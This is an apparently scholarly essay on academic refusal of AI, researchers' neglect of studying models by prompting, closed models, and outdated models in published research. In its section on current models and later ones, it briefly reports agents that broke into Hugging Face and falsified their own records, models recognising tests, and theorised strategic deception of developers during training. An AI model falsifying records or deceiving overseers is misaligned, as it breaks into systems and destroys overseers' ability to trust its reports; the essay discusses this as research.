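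Schimmack's remedy is disclosure, scrutiny and accountability. Andrea Reyes Elizondo, one of Guest's co-authors, discussed disclosure with a colleague in Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough*. They were writing about a scheme for declaring which research tasks someone has delegated to AI, not replying to Schimmack, but their point also applies to his remedy. Readers can learn from a declaration what a model did, but the declaration doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Schimmack takes full responsibility for his second post, in which he edited ChatGPT's summary of a debate he had held with it. That meets the objection for a blog post, but it would be harder for a researcher to take full responsibility for an analysis that she had delegated and couldn't check.

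Willighagen (2025), a researcher at Maastricht University, hesitated for other reasons. He writes in *AI Technologies in Academia* that he wanted to sign the Dutch letter but kept getting stuck on its opening paragraphs, which refer to the EU's AI Act and don't define AI. He turned to the Act and concluded that it doesn't apply to academia, which is why the signatories could only appeal to its spirit. But the exemption he quotes is for systems built solely for scientific research, which doesn't include commercial chatbots.

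He couldn't accept the classroom ban as written either, because much depends on when and how students use AI. He suspected that the ban might distract from the larger problem that essays no longer show what students know. He thought teachers who keep setting essays must ban AI from them, but that they might do better to change the test. He ended by urging his readers to sign. At least one signatory, then, may support the letter's general direction without accepting all of its demands.

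Downes (2025) argues that the paper has the wrong target. He agrees that universities need to defend values such as openness and sustainability, but says that attacking AI instead of directly defending those values helps their opponents.

### Using, teaching and studying

People who say they refuse AI may mean that they won't work with it, don't want it in their courses, or won't treat commercial models as objects of scientific study. The arguments for refusal support some of these positions much better than others.

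| Argument | Using models in one's own work | Having them in teaching | Studying them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, labour and copyright | Counts against it | Counts against it, on a larger scale | Counts against new prompts, but less against reading existing transcripts |
| Industry influence | Counts against dependence on a supplier | Counts against contracts and marketing | Counts against industry funding, and in favour of independent study |
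| Lack of consent | Counts against compulsory tools | Counts against compulsory tools | Doesn't apply to a willing researcher |
| Loss of skill | Applies mostly to people still learning | Strongest here | Hardly applies |
| Invented or copied text | Counts against relying on it | Counts against relying on it | Makes a useful finding |
| Form without meaning | Counts against trusting the content | Counts against trusting the content | Gives a hypothesis to test |

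The last column differs because a model's errors damage a researcher's work only when she relies on them, as the charge of research misconduct shows. A psychologist who cites a reference that a model invented has published something false, but she can accurately report that the model invented 12 references out of 50.

The Dutch signatories don't ask anyone to stop studying language models. They say academics have a duty to demystify and question "AI" in both research and teaching, and they want critical engagement with technology to continue. Mark Dingemanse, an early signatory, has co-written a study of how open supposedly open models are. The CCCC resolution applies only to the writing classroom. Sano-Franchini and colleagues come closer to refusing study. They propose opting out of "active use" until the products fit their values better, and prompting a model is active use whatever the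 purpose. But their subject is how to teach writing, and the proposal is explicitly temporary.

One of Bender's arguments does apply to studying models. She says research time is valuable and the pursuit of higher scores has taken up too much of it. This is a reason to study models less, or differently, but not to avoid them entirely. She wants developers to document their training data, and she wants each system tested thoroughly for its intended use before people rely on it. The separate objection that closed models can't support reproducible science is one of the disputes among AI researchers.

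### Can someone criticise a system without using it?

The CCCC resolution warns against treating refusal as a sign that a teacher is uninformed. That seems right, because plenty of the relevant knowledge doesn't come from using a chatbot. Using ChatGPT for years won't show someone what OpenAI paid workers in Kenya, whose books it copied or what its contracts with universities contain. A critic who learns these things from documents, court cases, interviews and journalism knows more about them than a heavy user who hasn't read those sources.

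Evidence of this kind also goes out of date. Bender's slides give the emissions from one procedure for training a language model as 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 57 times their figure for an average person's yearly emissions. The 284-tonne figure is from 2019, so it can't be used to work out the emissions from a prompt in 2026. Sending a prompt doesn't reveal its emissions either, so finding them takes measurements or the companies' own records.

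Claims about what current systems can do are different, because nobody can check them without a named model, a date and a description of the task. The Dutch signatories write that the technologies lack the capacities their makers advertise. Radboud University quotes the researchers as saying that AI is "not able to produce actual, qualitative academic work". In a 2025 address quoted by Writing Commons, Sano-Franchini said she didn't believe ChatGPT would ever get certain things right, such as citations. These may have been reasonable judgements of the models available at the time, but the Radboud quotation is from September 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models of that time.

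The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports that Bender said in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. She probably means that nothing in the way a model produces text ties it to the truth. If models were literally right only by chance, they would score about 25% on a test with four options per question, but her own slides list multiple-choice tests among the things that large language models are good for. Hers is a theoretical claim about how models work, but the comparison with a toy makes it sound like a claim about how often they are right, which someone would have to measure.

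History can't replace such measurements either. *70 years of AI hype* (2025) recommends Guest's paper for its old quotations about AI, some of which sound current. Downes thinks quoting old sources weakens the paper, and complains that it relies on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, writing in 2000, for an argument against neural networks. Old quotations are good evidence that people have overstated AI before, but not of what a model can do now.

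A critic can rely on other people's observations. A doctor who has never smoked can warn patients about smoking because other people have studied smokers. Bender's slides, for example, cite two 2019 papers showing that BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of language understanding partly by exploiting shallow cues, such as the words that two sentences had in common. The researchers had to test the model to find that out, but Bender could cite their results without repeating the tests. She would need newer studies to say the same of a current model.

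Refusers can also point out that using models doesn't guarantee good judgement about them. Users misdiagnosed GPT-4's laziness in the winter of 2023, and people who talk to models for hours can come to see depth in the transcripts that others don't. If Bender is right that readers supply much of the meaning themselves, a user's sense that a model understands her is weak evidence that it does. But the same doubt applies to the impression of someone who tried a chatbot once and remembers it as stupid.

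Some disputes about capability wouldn't change a refuser's decision. At the Computer History Museum, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck, who led the *Sparks* study of GPT-4, on whether chatbots really understand. A person who objects to how companies obtained their training data could accept all of Bubeck's arguments and still refuse to use a chatbot.

If someone who refuses to use language models asks a colleague to run prompts for her, the company receives the same money and uses the same energy as if she had sent them herself. She can mostly avoid this by reading transcripts and results that other people have already published, but then her claims about current models depend on what those people chose to test, and she can't ask the model a follow-up question.

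## What discourages AI researchers from studying models by talking to them?

Critics who won't use a model depend on other people's transcripts and results. AI researchers seem well placed to supply these, because they have the technical skill and most of them already use the models.

### How much contact do AI researchers have with models?

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that 98% of AI experts had used a chatbot about two years after ChatGPT's release, compared with a third of American adults. Among users, 61% of the experts and 33% of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful. But Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, so the 98% includes experts who tried one once as well as those who talk to one every day.

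In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) allowed some reviewers to use language models for limited purposes and banned others from using them at all. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed 1,486 people who had handled ICML papers that year. Among reviewers with permission, 91.5% said they had used a model. So did 22.5% of reviewers under the ban, even though the survey excluded people the organisers had already caught breaking it. Fewer than a tenth of those eligible answered, so the figures may not represent everyone, but these researchers don't seem to avoid language models.

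The reviewers mainly used models to polish their own text and understand the paper under review, which is using a model for work, not studying it. Two other surveys have the same limitation. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025) cites one by Liao and colleagues, in which 81% of 816 researchers used language models in their work, and computer scientists were more open about it than others. In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026), 70 of 92 people who had selected papers for software engineering conferences said they reviewed more than five papers a year involving language models, but many such papers use a model as a tool for finding bugs or writing tests.

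No survey seems to have measured how much time AI researchers spend examining a model's behaviour for its own sake. The belief that they neglect it rests on anecdotes, such as complaints on forums and Anna Salamon's account of ignoring models for years. Ari Holtzman and Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, who defend the practice, write that all researchers in the field prompt models to understand them. If Holtzman and Tan are right, researchers do it but don't regard it as proper research, which may explain why they rarely do it carefully or publish what they find.

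### The low status of prompting

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, a 2025 NeurIPS position paper, Holtzman and Tan argue that prompting began to lose respect when studies showed that small changes in wording could drastically change a model's performance. Many researchers concluded that the field should get rid of prompting. Machine learning researchers also tend to prize new algorithms and training methods, and some kept building specialised systems even when a large general model with a good prompt did better.

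Holtzman and Tan suggest that once an idea from prompting has earned respect, people stop calling it prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting became known as "inference-time compute" after developers built it into training. The makers of DSPy, a tool that improves prompts automatically, describe it as "programming—not prompting".

The complaint about names is only partly fair. To make a reasoning model, developers change the weights, which no prompt can do, so a new name is reasonable. Holtzman and Tan also count Constitutional AI as prompting. In this method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. The prompts produce the training data, but the training makes the change last. Holtzman and Tan define prompting as any interaction in natural language combined with observation of the result, which includes a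 large part of the field. They call their history an interpretation, and they didn't survey researchers' opinions. They are more convincing on where the ideas came from, since people did discover few-shot learning and chain-of-thought by trying prompts.

Critics of prompting sometimes call it trivial because it only involves typing, or too laborious because they have to do it by hand. Holtzman and Tan reply that trying a prompt is usually faster and cheaper than retraining a model, though they admit this is hard to prove. Critics also complain that prompting lacks mathematics, and Holtzman and Tan answer that plant breeders had reliable methods long before anyone understood genes. They think people who believe a real contribution must involve training a model are confusing prestige with scientific value.

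Their answer to the objection about brittleness is that a comma that seems meaningless to a person may have tended to accompany correct answers in the training text when it was correctly placed. If the model does worse without the comma, it has picked up on that pattern, and the investigator has learned something about the model. This is a good reply for someone studying the model, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs a product to work whatever her customers type.

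The objection they handle least well is "prompt hacking", in which a researcher tries many prompts and reports the best score. They say a model can't answer anything without a prompt, so a better score from a better prompt reflects a real ability of the model and prompt together. But some of the improvement may be luck. Suppose 50 prompts are equally good, and the model would get 70% of questions right with each in the long run. On a test of 100 questions, the best of the 50 would be expected to score about 80% if the results were independent. All the prompts are tested on the same questions, so the results wouldn't be fully independent and the inflation would be smaller. The researcher can correct for it by running the winning prompt on fresh questions, and she should spend as much effort on prompts for any other model in the comparison.

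Critics also worry that a discovery about one model won't hold for others. Holtzman and Tan point out that few-shot learning and chain-of-thought work in many model families, at least when the models are large enough. But those are prompting's great successes, and some findings, such as the goblin verbal tic, are specific to one developer's training.

Prompting's low status may also be partly deserved. Anyone can do it, and Holtzman and Tan concede that many people do it without rigour. They rightly say that this is no argument against doing it rigorously, but a reviewer who has read twenty careless prompting papers will probably be suspicious of the next one.

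### Behaviour and mechanism

Holtzman and Tan think researchers unfairly prefer mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. They compare it with talking to models, using a scheme that David Marr published in 1982 for explaining any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system does and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers how its physical parts carry them out. In a language model, the weights and activations are the closest equivalent to physical parts.

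Prompting can show whether a model correctly does addition on a clock face, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock, and which sums it gets wrong. Nanda and colleagues took apart small models trained on sums of this kind and found that they treated each number as an angle and added by rotating around a circle, which no conversation would have revealed. But these models were small and had only one task, and Holtzman and Tan doubt that anyone can reverse-engineer a model with billions of weights in the same way. They therefore assign prompting to the computational level and mechanistic work to the implementation level, and expect the two to meet at the algorithmic level. They also accept that prompting can't be used on models too small to follow language, and that investigators can fool themselves by assuming a model uses words the way they do.

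Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede of Purdue University argue in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* that researchers can't interpret a model's internals properly until they have studied its behaviour. Their main example is finding out whether a model believes something, such as that China is bigger than the Vatican. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate classifier, on the model's activations for sentences labelled true or false. If the probe then sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain some information that correlates with truth. One early probe failed on sentences containing negations, and later work has overcome many such problems. But experts also believe most of the true sentences in such a dataset, so the probe may have learned to detect expert opinion instead.

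Even a reliable truth detector might not show what a model believes. An engineer may design a bridge for a load that she doesn't expect it to carry. Philosophers call this acceptance, because she acts on the assumption without believing it. To tell acceptance from belief, someone has to change the evidence and the practical stakes separately and see which changes what she does. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too crude to make this distinction in a model, so researchers have to watch how the model behaves across many situations.

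The argument comes from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues made a similar case in 2017. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in the electric field they produce. Scientists had applied signals to the whole body of the fish to study how they avoid jamming one another. When the scientists watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals come mostly from other fish, while prey affects only a small area of the body. They then tried small, local signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

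This supports studying behaviour, but it doesn't show that talking to a model is enough. Friedman and Duede want severe tests, meaning tests that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false, and few casual conversations qualify. They cite an experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their views, for example on banning single-use plastics, and then gave them a choice between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had read or argued about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. The experiment required careful design but no access to the weights. Friedman and Duede also acknowledge that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being observed, and that models' descriptions of their own workings are often misleading. An interpretability researcher could reasonably reply that looking inside a model is most useful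 in these cases.

### Closed models as objects of study

A researcher who respects behavioural evidence may still refuse to study ChatGPT because she can't repeat the experiment. In a 2023 post called *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Anna Rogers, who works on natural language processing, proposed that nobody should have to use a baseline that isn't open and reasonably reproducible (quoted in Willison, 2023). A baseline is the existing system that researchers compare a new one with. She also made the much stronger claim that, for scientific purposes, closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied". *Mind your Language (Model)* (Luccioni and Rogers, 2023) checked common claims about language models, such as that they are robust and owe their performance mainly to their size, and pointed out gaps in the evidence.

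The rule about baselines is easy to accept because, without it, a reviewer could demand that a doctoral student compare her method with a commercial product that may have changed by the time anyone reads the paper. The claim that nobody can study such a product is harder to defend. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) details the conclusions that researchers cannot draw from a closed model.

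Michaelov and colleagues argue in part that hidden instructions and silent updates make chat products hard to study. Older models also become unavailable. They point to a 2023 study that tracked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over three months and found that accuracy at recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. Both versions of GPT-3.5 in that study have since been withdrawn, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

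Chatting with a model doesn't reveal the probabilities it assigns to words, and careful record-keeping can't fix this. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model's predictions fit basic physics. She gives it a story in which Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead, then compares the probabilities of "leaves", which would work, and "water", which wouldn't. Both words are unlikely, so the model may never produce either, and a list of its answers won't show the difference. With downloaded weights, she can read both probabilities directly. If she asks a chatbot which word makes more sense, she is testing its ability to answer questions about sentences, which is a different task and may favour larger models with more training as assistants.

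Michaelov and colleagues consider closed models, as companies currently offer them, unsuitable for most work that evaluates models, compares them or explains their behaviour. They accept closed models for existence proofs, which show that some system can do a task at least once, and for producing solutions that people can check, such as mathematical proofs. They also think that researchers who study the effects of AI on people should usually examine the products people use. They want reviewers to be able to reject a paper that uses a closed model without justifying the choice or limiting its conclusions.

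Most of this objection affects the choice of model more than the decision to study one. Researchers investigating a general feature of language models can talk to an open-weight model, which hosting companies now run cheaply for people without the necessary hardware. But anyone who wants to know what ChatGPT tells distressed users has to study ChatGPT. The results will describe the product only as it was when tested and may soon be outdated, but that is a reason to record its behaviour while it is still available. The objection is right that such results don't show how language models work in general.

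The objection to closed models doesn't seem to keep many researchers away. According to Michaelov and colleagues, the use of closed models in research is common and in many cases growing. They know of only one research venue with a policy on the subject. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for computational linguistics conferences, advises reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. This protects researchers who avoid closed models without penalising those who study them.

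### Whether current models say anything about later ones

Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, pay little attention to current models for a different reason. They worry about systems far more capable than people and expect the most serious problems to appear only in those systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of this view.

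Some researchers think that talking to models reveals little about whether more powerful systems will be safe. To deceive its developers strategically, a model has to understand that it is in training, expect to have more freedom later, and behave well until then. GPT-3 understood its situation far too poorly to do this, so its failure to do so wasn't evidence about its successors. A model that can do it will seem as well behaved in conversation as a trustworthy one, so an investigator who finds nothing wrong learns very little from either kind of model. Developers also may not get a second chance if a very powerful system turns out badly, so they can't rely on the usual method of waiting for a failure and fixing it. These researchers therefore think the important work is to understand in theory what goals such a system would have, and that talking to a chatbot is at best a distraction.

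Someone who is already confident in the theory will also learn little from an experiment that comes out as she predicted. If it comes out differently, she may have reasons to think the result won't carry over to more powerful systems. Each response can be reasonable in a particular case, but if she always has one or the other available, no evidence from any existing system can count against her theory.

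The case for studying current models depends partly on how similar future ones will be. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a report on interviews with AI safety experts, many respondents expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up language model with some adjustments and software that lets it act on its own. A smaller group thought it would take larger breakthroughs. If the larger group is right, the habits that training produces in today's models are evidence about the future systems that worry theorists. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a much more capable system of the same type may still behave differently.

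The argument that current models are too simple to show anything relevant has also become much harder to make. Models now sometimes recognise tests, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 falsified some of their own records, though neither behaviour is the long-term deception that the theorists fear.

The argument is also stronger when models behave well than when they behave badly. Theorists are right that a model might behave well in a thousand conversations and a more capable successor might still behave badly. But if a model falsifies its records, that shows an ordinary training process can produce the behaviour, whatever more capable models do. So the theory gives researchers a good reason not to be reassured by conversations with a model, but only a weak reason to avoid talking to it. A theorist could even use conversations to test her own understanding, by writing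 down what her theory implies about the next model before its release and then talking to that model.

It is unclear how many people the theory-first view discourages from talking to models. The view belongs to alignment research, so it can't explain the habits of machine learning researchers who have never thought about superintelligence. Buck Shlegeris's call for black-box investigators also came from the AI safety community and was meant to help with alignment.

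### Fear of looking credulous

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient. He had spent months talking to it, originally to check whether it would produce hate speech. Google said the evidence didn't support his claim, put him on leave, and dismissed him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules. The transcript he published combined several sessions. Early in it, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true.

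The question is leading, so the transcript is poor evidence of sentience. Many people concluded more broadly that someone who talks to a model for long enough may start to believe what it says. A researcher who remembers how widely people mocked Lemoine could easily decide to keep her long conversations with models to herself, or not to have them.

This effect of the Lemoine case is a conjecture. No study seems to have examined whether the case changed what researchers did, and Google said it dismissed Lemoine for disclosing confidential information. The suspicion is real, since even a sympathetic reader of Salamon's post worried about warped judgement. But the risk to a researcher's reputation must depend heavily on her subject. Nobody would think her gullible for reporting which ciphers a model can handle. The Lemoine case could help explain why researchers avoid questions about a model's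 feelings, but it's a poor explanation for any neglect of its other behaviour.

### What reviewers and employers reward

Official policy is fairly favourable to this kind of work. ACL (2023), a major conference on computational linguistics, told reviewers that it welcomed analysis of models, and that better performance and complex mathematics were neither necessary nor sufficient for a good paper. It asked them to consider what the field had learned from the paper. A careful study of a model's behaviour could do well by that standard.

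Reviewers don't always follow such instructions. The University of Edinburgh's *Advice on reviewing* (2025) reproduces a chart from LazyReview, a dataset of superficial objections in peer reviews. "Not novel" is one of the most frequent, and the other categories include "simple method", "not surprising" and "not SOTA", meaning the paper doesn't beat the best existing score. A study based on conversations could draw any of these objections. Its method is simple by design, it has no score to improve, and a striking observation can seem obvious once pointed out. But the chart doesn't show that reviewers raise these objections more often against prompting papers than against others. Testing that would require comparing papers of similar quality.

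Reviewers are also short of time. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to Kim and colleagues. A reviewer can check a table of benchmark scores in a few minutes, but judging an interpretation of forty transcripts requires reading at least some of them. This probably puts qualitative work at a disadvantage, though that too is a guess.

There is even less evidence about careers. Holtzman and Tan suggest that the field's rewards "may inadvertently discourage" researchers from investigating behaviour. There seem to be no figures on whether hiring committees or funders favour people who train models or build benchmarks over people who observe models closely. Some exploratory work has brought its authors recognition, including the chain-of-thought paper and the *Sparks* study of GPT-4. But for a doctoral student, a month spent building a benchmark has a more predictable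 result than a month spent reading transcripts, which may not lead to a discovery like those.

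## How does avoidance affect what people collectively believe about AI?

Most people don't test language models beyond asking a chatbot an occasional question. Much of what they believe about AI comes from studies, news reports and other people's stories. Avoidance could distort those beliefs if researchers test old models, or none, and describe the results as facts about AI. Readers who accept those claims could end up thinking AI can do less, or more, than it can. To say that avoidance misleads people this way, we need evidence for each step. People can also misjudge AI by relying on memory, without reading any research.

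### Old models in the research record

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the models in academic papers trail the best ones available. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model" or "ChatGPT", and found 112,303. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping the 18,574 papers in which researchers had given a named model a practical task, in a field such as medicine, law or programming, and reported a numerical result.

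Gringras and Salahshoor compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score, with GPT-5 set at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points.

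The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year. Researchers moved to newer models, but the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year, so they kept up with only about two thirds of the progress. In papers from early 2026, the most common model was GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. But about 17% of papers included the best model available, and the median gap varied by field, from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education.

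A study of an old model does less harm if readers know that its results apply only to that model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, and that the odds of this rise by about 23% with each year of publication. Two people coded a sample of abstracts to calibrate the 52.5% estimate, which would have been 50.2% using only one coder's judgements and 58.6% using only the other's. Some of the general conclusions may be justified, because a study of many leading models can support a general claim, and the coding doesn't distinguish such a study from a test of one weak model.

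Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this danger with an imaginary study. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, on clinical diagnosis, without tools or reasoning. They write in their abstract that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. Although nobody has lied, a doctor never learns which model failed and reasonably concludes that AI can't diagnose patients.

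Gringras and Salahshoor counted how many papers combined these three faults: the best model was at least 12 points behind, the researchers had used or described its settings inadequately, and the abstract drew a general conclusion without any comparison with people. In fields where Gringras and Salahshoor would expect such a comparison, 8.9% of papers had all three faults. The figure was 36.8% under a looser definition, in which either a general conclusion or a missing comparison was enough for the third fault.

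### How reliable is the ten-point gap?

The 10.45 figure is a rough estimate, because most researchers don't say when they ran their tests. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could search gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. The median was 3.52 in the 746 papers that had a stated date and a model with an ECI score, and at least a quarter of these researchers had tested the best model available.

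The papers that state when testing took place may be unusual. Medical researchers state the date much more often than researchers who test programming (28% against 5%), and people who record it may also choose their models more carefully. But perhaps testing typically happens about a year before publication, in which case the two methods nearly agree. Most researchers would then have been only a little behind when they ran their tests, and their results would have become more outdated before publication. The gap at publication would still be roughly 15 points, so readers would be no better off, but it would be due more to slow publication than to avoidance of current models.

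Many researchers also write only "ChatGPT", without saying which model it was running. Gringras and Salahshoor count this as GPT-3.5 in their audit. They counted GPT-3.5 or something older as the best model in 810 papers from 2025, but only 174 of those papers named such a model. When they instead used the model that ChatGPT was more likely to be running at the time, the median gap fell to 9.01. This problem matters much less than the assumption about dates.

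Gringras and Salahshoor didn't find larger gaps in papers with negative conclusions about AI than in papers with positive ones, though they had expected to, as would be the case if outdated models made AI look bad. Their estimate was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to +0.20. This counts against the idea that researchers are pessimistic about AI because they test old models. The literature could still be out of date, since someone can be enthusiastic about GPT-4 and understate what a newer model can do.

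The audit can't show why researchers chose the models they did, or whether any result would change with a newer one. Price, access, and a wish to repeat earlier work on the same system may explain some of the lag, and none of these is a reluctance to look at models. Every paper in the audit is by people who tested a model, so the audit contains no evidence about academics who never test them.

### The oldest models in the strongest studies

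Medicine has a similar problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 and measured the age of the models instead of their capability. In 5,775 of the papers, the title or abstract named a model with a known release date. The mean time from the release of the newest such model to the paper's publication rose from 4.0 months to 18.2. Some increase was unavoidable, because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023. If researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of model families, the mean would have reached 32.8 months.

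Randomised trials, which doctors usually trust more than other studies, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released seven quarters before the trial was published. For preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, the median gap was one quarter.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the length of the trials. They found that 62% of trials had tested a family that no longer received new versions, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other research. But only 22 trials are in that group, and the comparison is partly circular. In the audit, a paper that names a family such as GPT-4 is counted as having tested the latest version available at publication, even if the researchers used one from two years earlier. This makes a slow trial look more up to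 date than it was. A long trial is also more likely to have begun when GPT-3.5 was a sensible choice, so length and choice of model are hard to separate.

This audit also groups "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, and half of the trials gave no version in their title or abstract. Some trials that look outdated may therefore have tested a newer model. It is fairly clear that much of the best medical evidence concerns old models, but the reason is unclear.

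Iacono (2026) argues in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* that old evidence can still be useful. Iacono picked 40 studies by hand to cover a wide range of subjects, so the results don't represent the whole field. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared, and 35 of the studies included a model family with a newer version already available. The researchers had clearly repeated some of their tests on a successor in only three.

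Iacono mainly argues that claims go out of date at different rates. If GPT-4o scored 68% on a test in September 2024, that will always be true, but "Large language models achieve 68%" may be false by the time anyone reads it. A study of whether students trust a chatbot, or how a clinic fits one into its work, may remain informative for years because it is largely about people. Claims that AI can't do something go out of date much faster, and so do error rates. According to developers' figures cited by Iacono, GPT-5 made about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on questions that involved searching the web.

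None of these studies followed a claim from a paper to a reader. Gringras and Salahshoor say they did not trace any chains of citations, and they didn't measure how readers interpret the abstracts. The story of the misinformed doctor is plausible but hypothetical.

### Free chatbots and public opinion

Personal experience may shape most people's beliefs about AI more than research does. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote of "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability" between two groups. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes them. One group has tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and remembers its silly mistakes. The other uses the latest models in harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code for professional programming, maths and research. Karpathy thinks the groups are talking past each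 other.

Karpathy was describing what he saw online, and gave no data on how many people belong to either group. His claim fits what surveys show about light use. But the use of old models is only part of his explanation. Another part is that developers can improve a model efficiently when software can check its answers, such as by running tests on code. Writing and advice have no such check, and models have improved less at them.

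Someone who asks the best available model to improve a wedding speech may correctly conclude that models have improved little at speeches since last year. If she also concludes that AI as a whole has stalled, she won't discover her mistake by buying a more expensive subscription unless she also tries a different kind of task. A programmer who watches a model reorganise an entire codebase can make the opposite mistake and assume it gives equally good advice about a divorce.

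Axios' *The three realities of AI* divides people into three camps. Power users run AI agents around the clock, doubters still think of glitchy chatbots, and resisters supposedly understand AI and want no part of it. No survey supports these categories, and plenty of people probably don't fit any of them. Separating doubters from resisters is still helpful, because a person can know what a model does and object to it anyway. But Axios' examples of resistance are mostly protests and attacks, such as gunfire at a legislator's home, which don't show how well anyone involved understood the technology.

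Axios also cites a finding by Anthropic that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. This may be because practice teaches people what models can do. But people who fail at first may also give up, which would make experienced users disproportionately people who found that the tools worked.

### Do users and non-users have different beliefs?

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), an online survey, most non-users had negative opinions of what generative AI can do, while users were overwhelmingly positive. Users were also much more likely to remember a good experience. However, non-users made up only 6.5% of the sample.

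The difference could arise because using the tools improved people's opinions of them, or because people who already thought the tools were useless never tried them. A survey at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show who was right, because it measured opinions, and someone can think poorly of AI without being wrong about any facts.

Comparing the same people before and after they use a model removes part of this problem. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), participants rated generative AI before and after working with it on scientific ideas. Their average rating of its helpfulness across six research-design tasks rose from 3.250 to 3.567, the largest increase on any measure. But they became less optimistic about its efficiency and about how well they could fit it into their research. Working with the model seems to have changed their beliefs only slightly.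 A higher rating may mean participants had learned something true about the model, or only that it had impressed them.

A better experiment would recruit people who don't use models and give a randomly chosen half of them access to a current one for a month. The researchers would then ask everyone, for example, whether that model can find the error in a particular program or notice that a quotation is invented. They would check the answers by testing the model on the same problems. If the people with access did better, that would show that access had made their beliefs more accurate. Published work of this kind is hard to find.

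### Why using AI doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs

If people were wrong about AI only because they avoided it, regular users should be right, at least about their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR tested this with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

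Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers probably misjudged how AI affected their speed because they did each task only once. A developer who finishes in two hours can't see how long she would have taken without AI, and watching a model write code may feel like quick progress. Ordinary work doesn't provide that comparison, but she could create one by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, recording her times, and comparing the averages after a few months. The trial is a good reason to distrust impressions formed while using a model for work, but not a reason to avoid studying models. It also measured only time, and a developer who is wrong about the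 time saved may still be right about which programs the model can write.

The result is now out of date too. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

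METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI would help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people too. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, and by more than its estimates suggest. Citing the 2025 trial today as proof that AI slows programmers down repeats the mistake of testing GPT-3.5 and drawing conclusions about AI in general.

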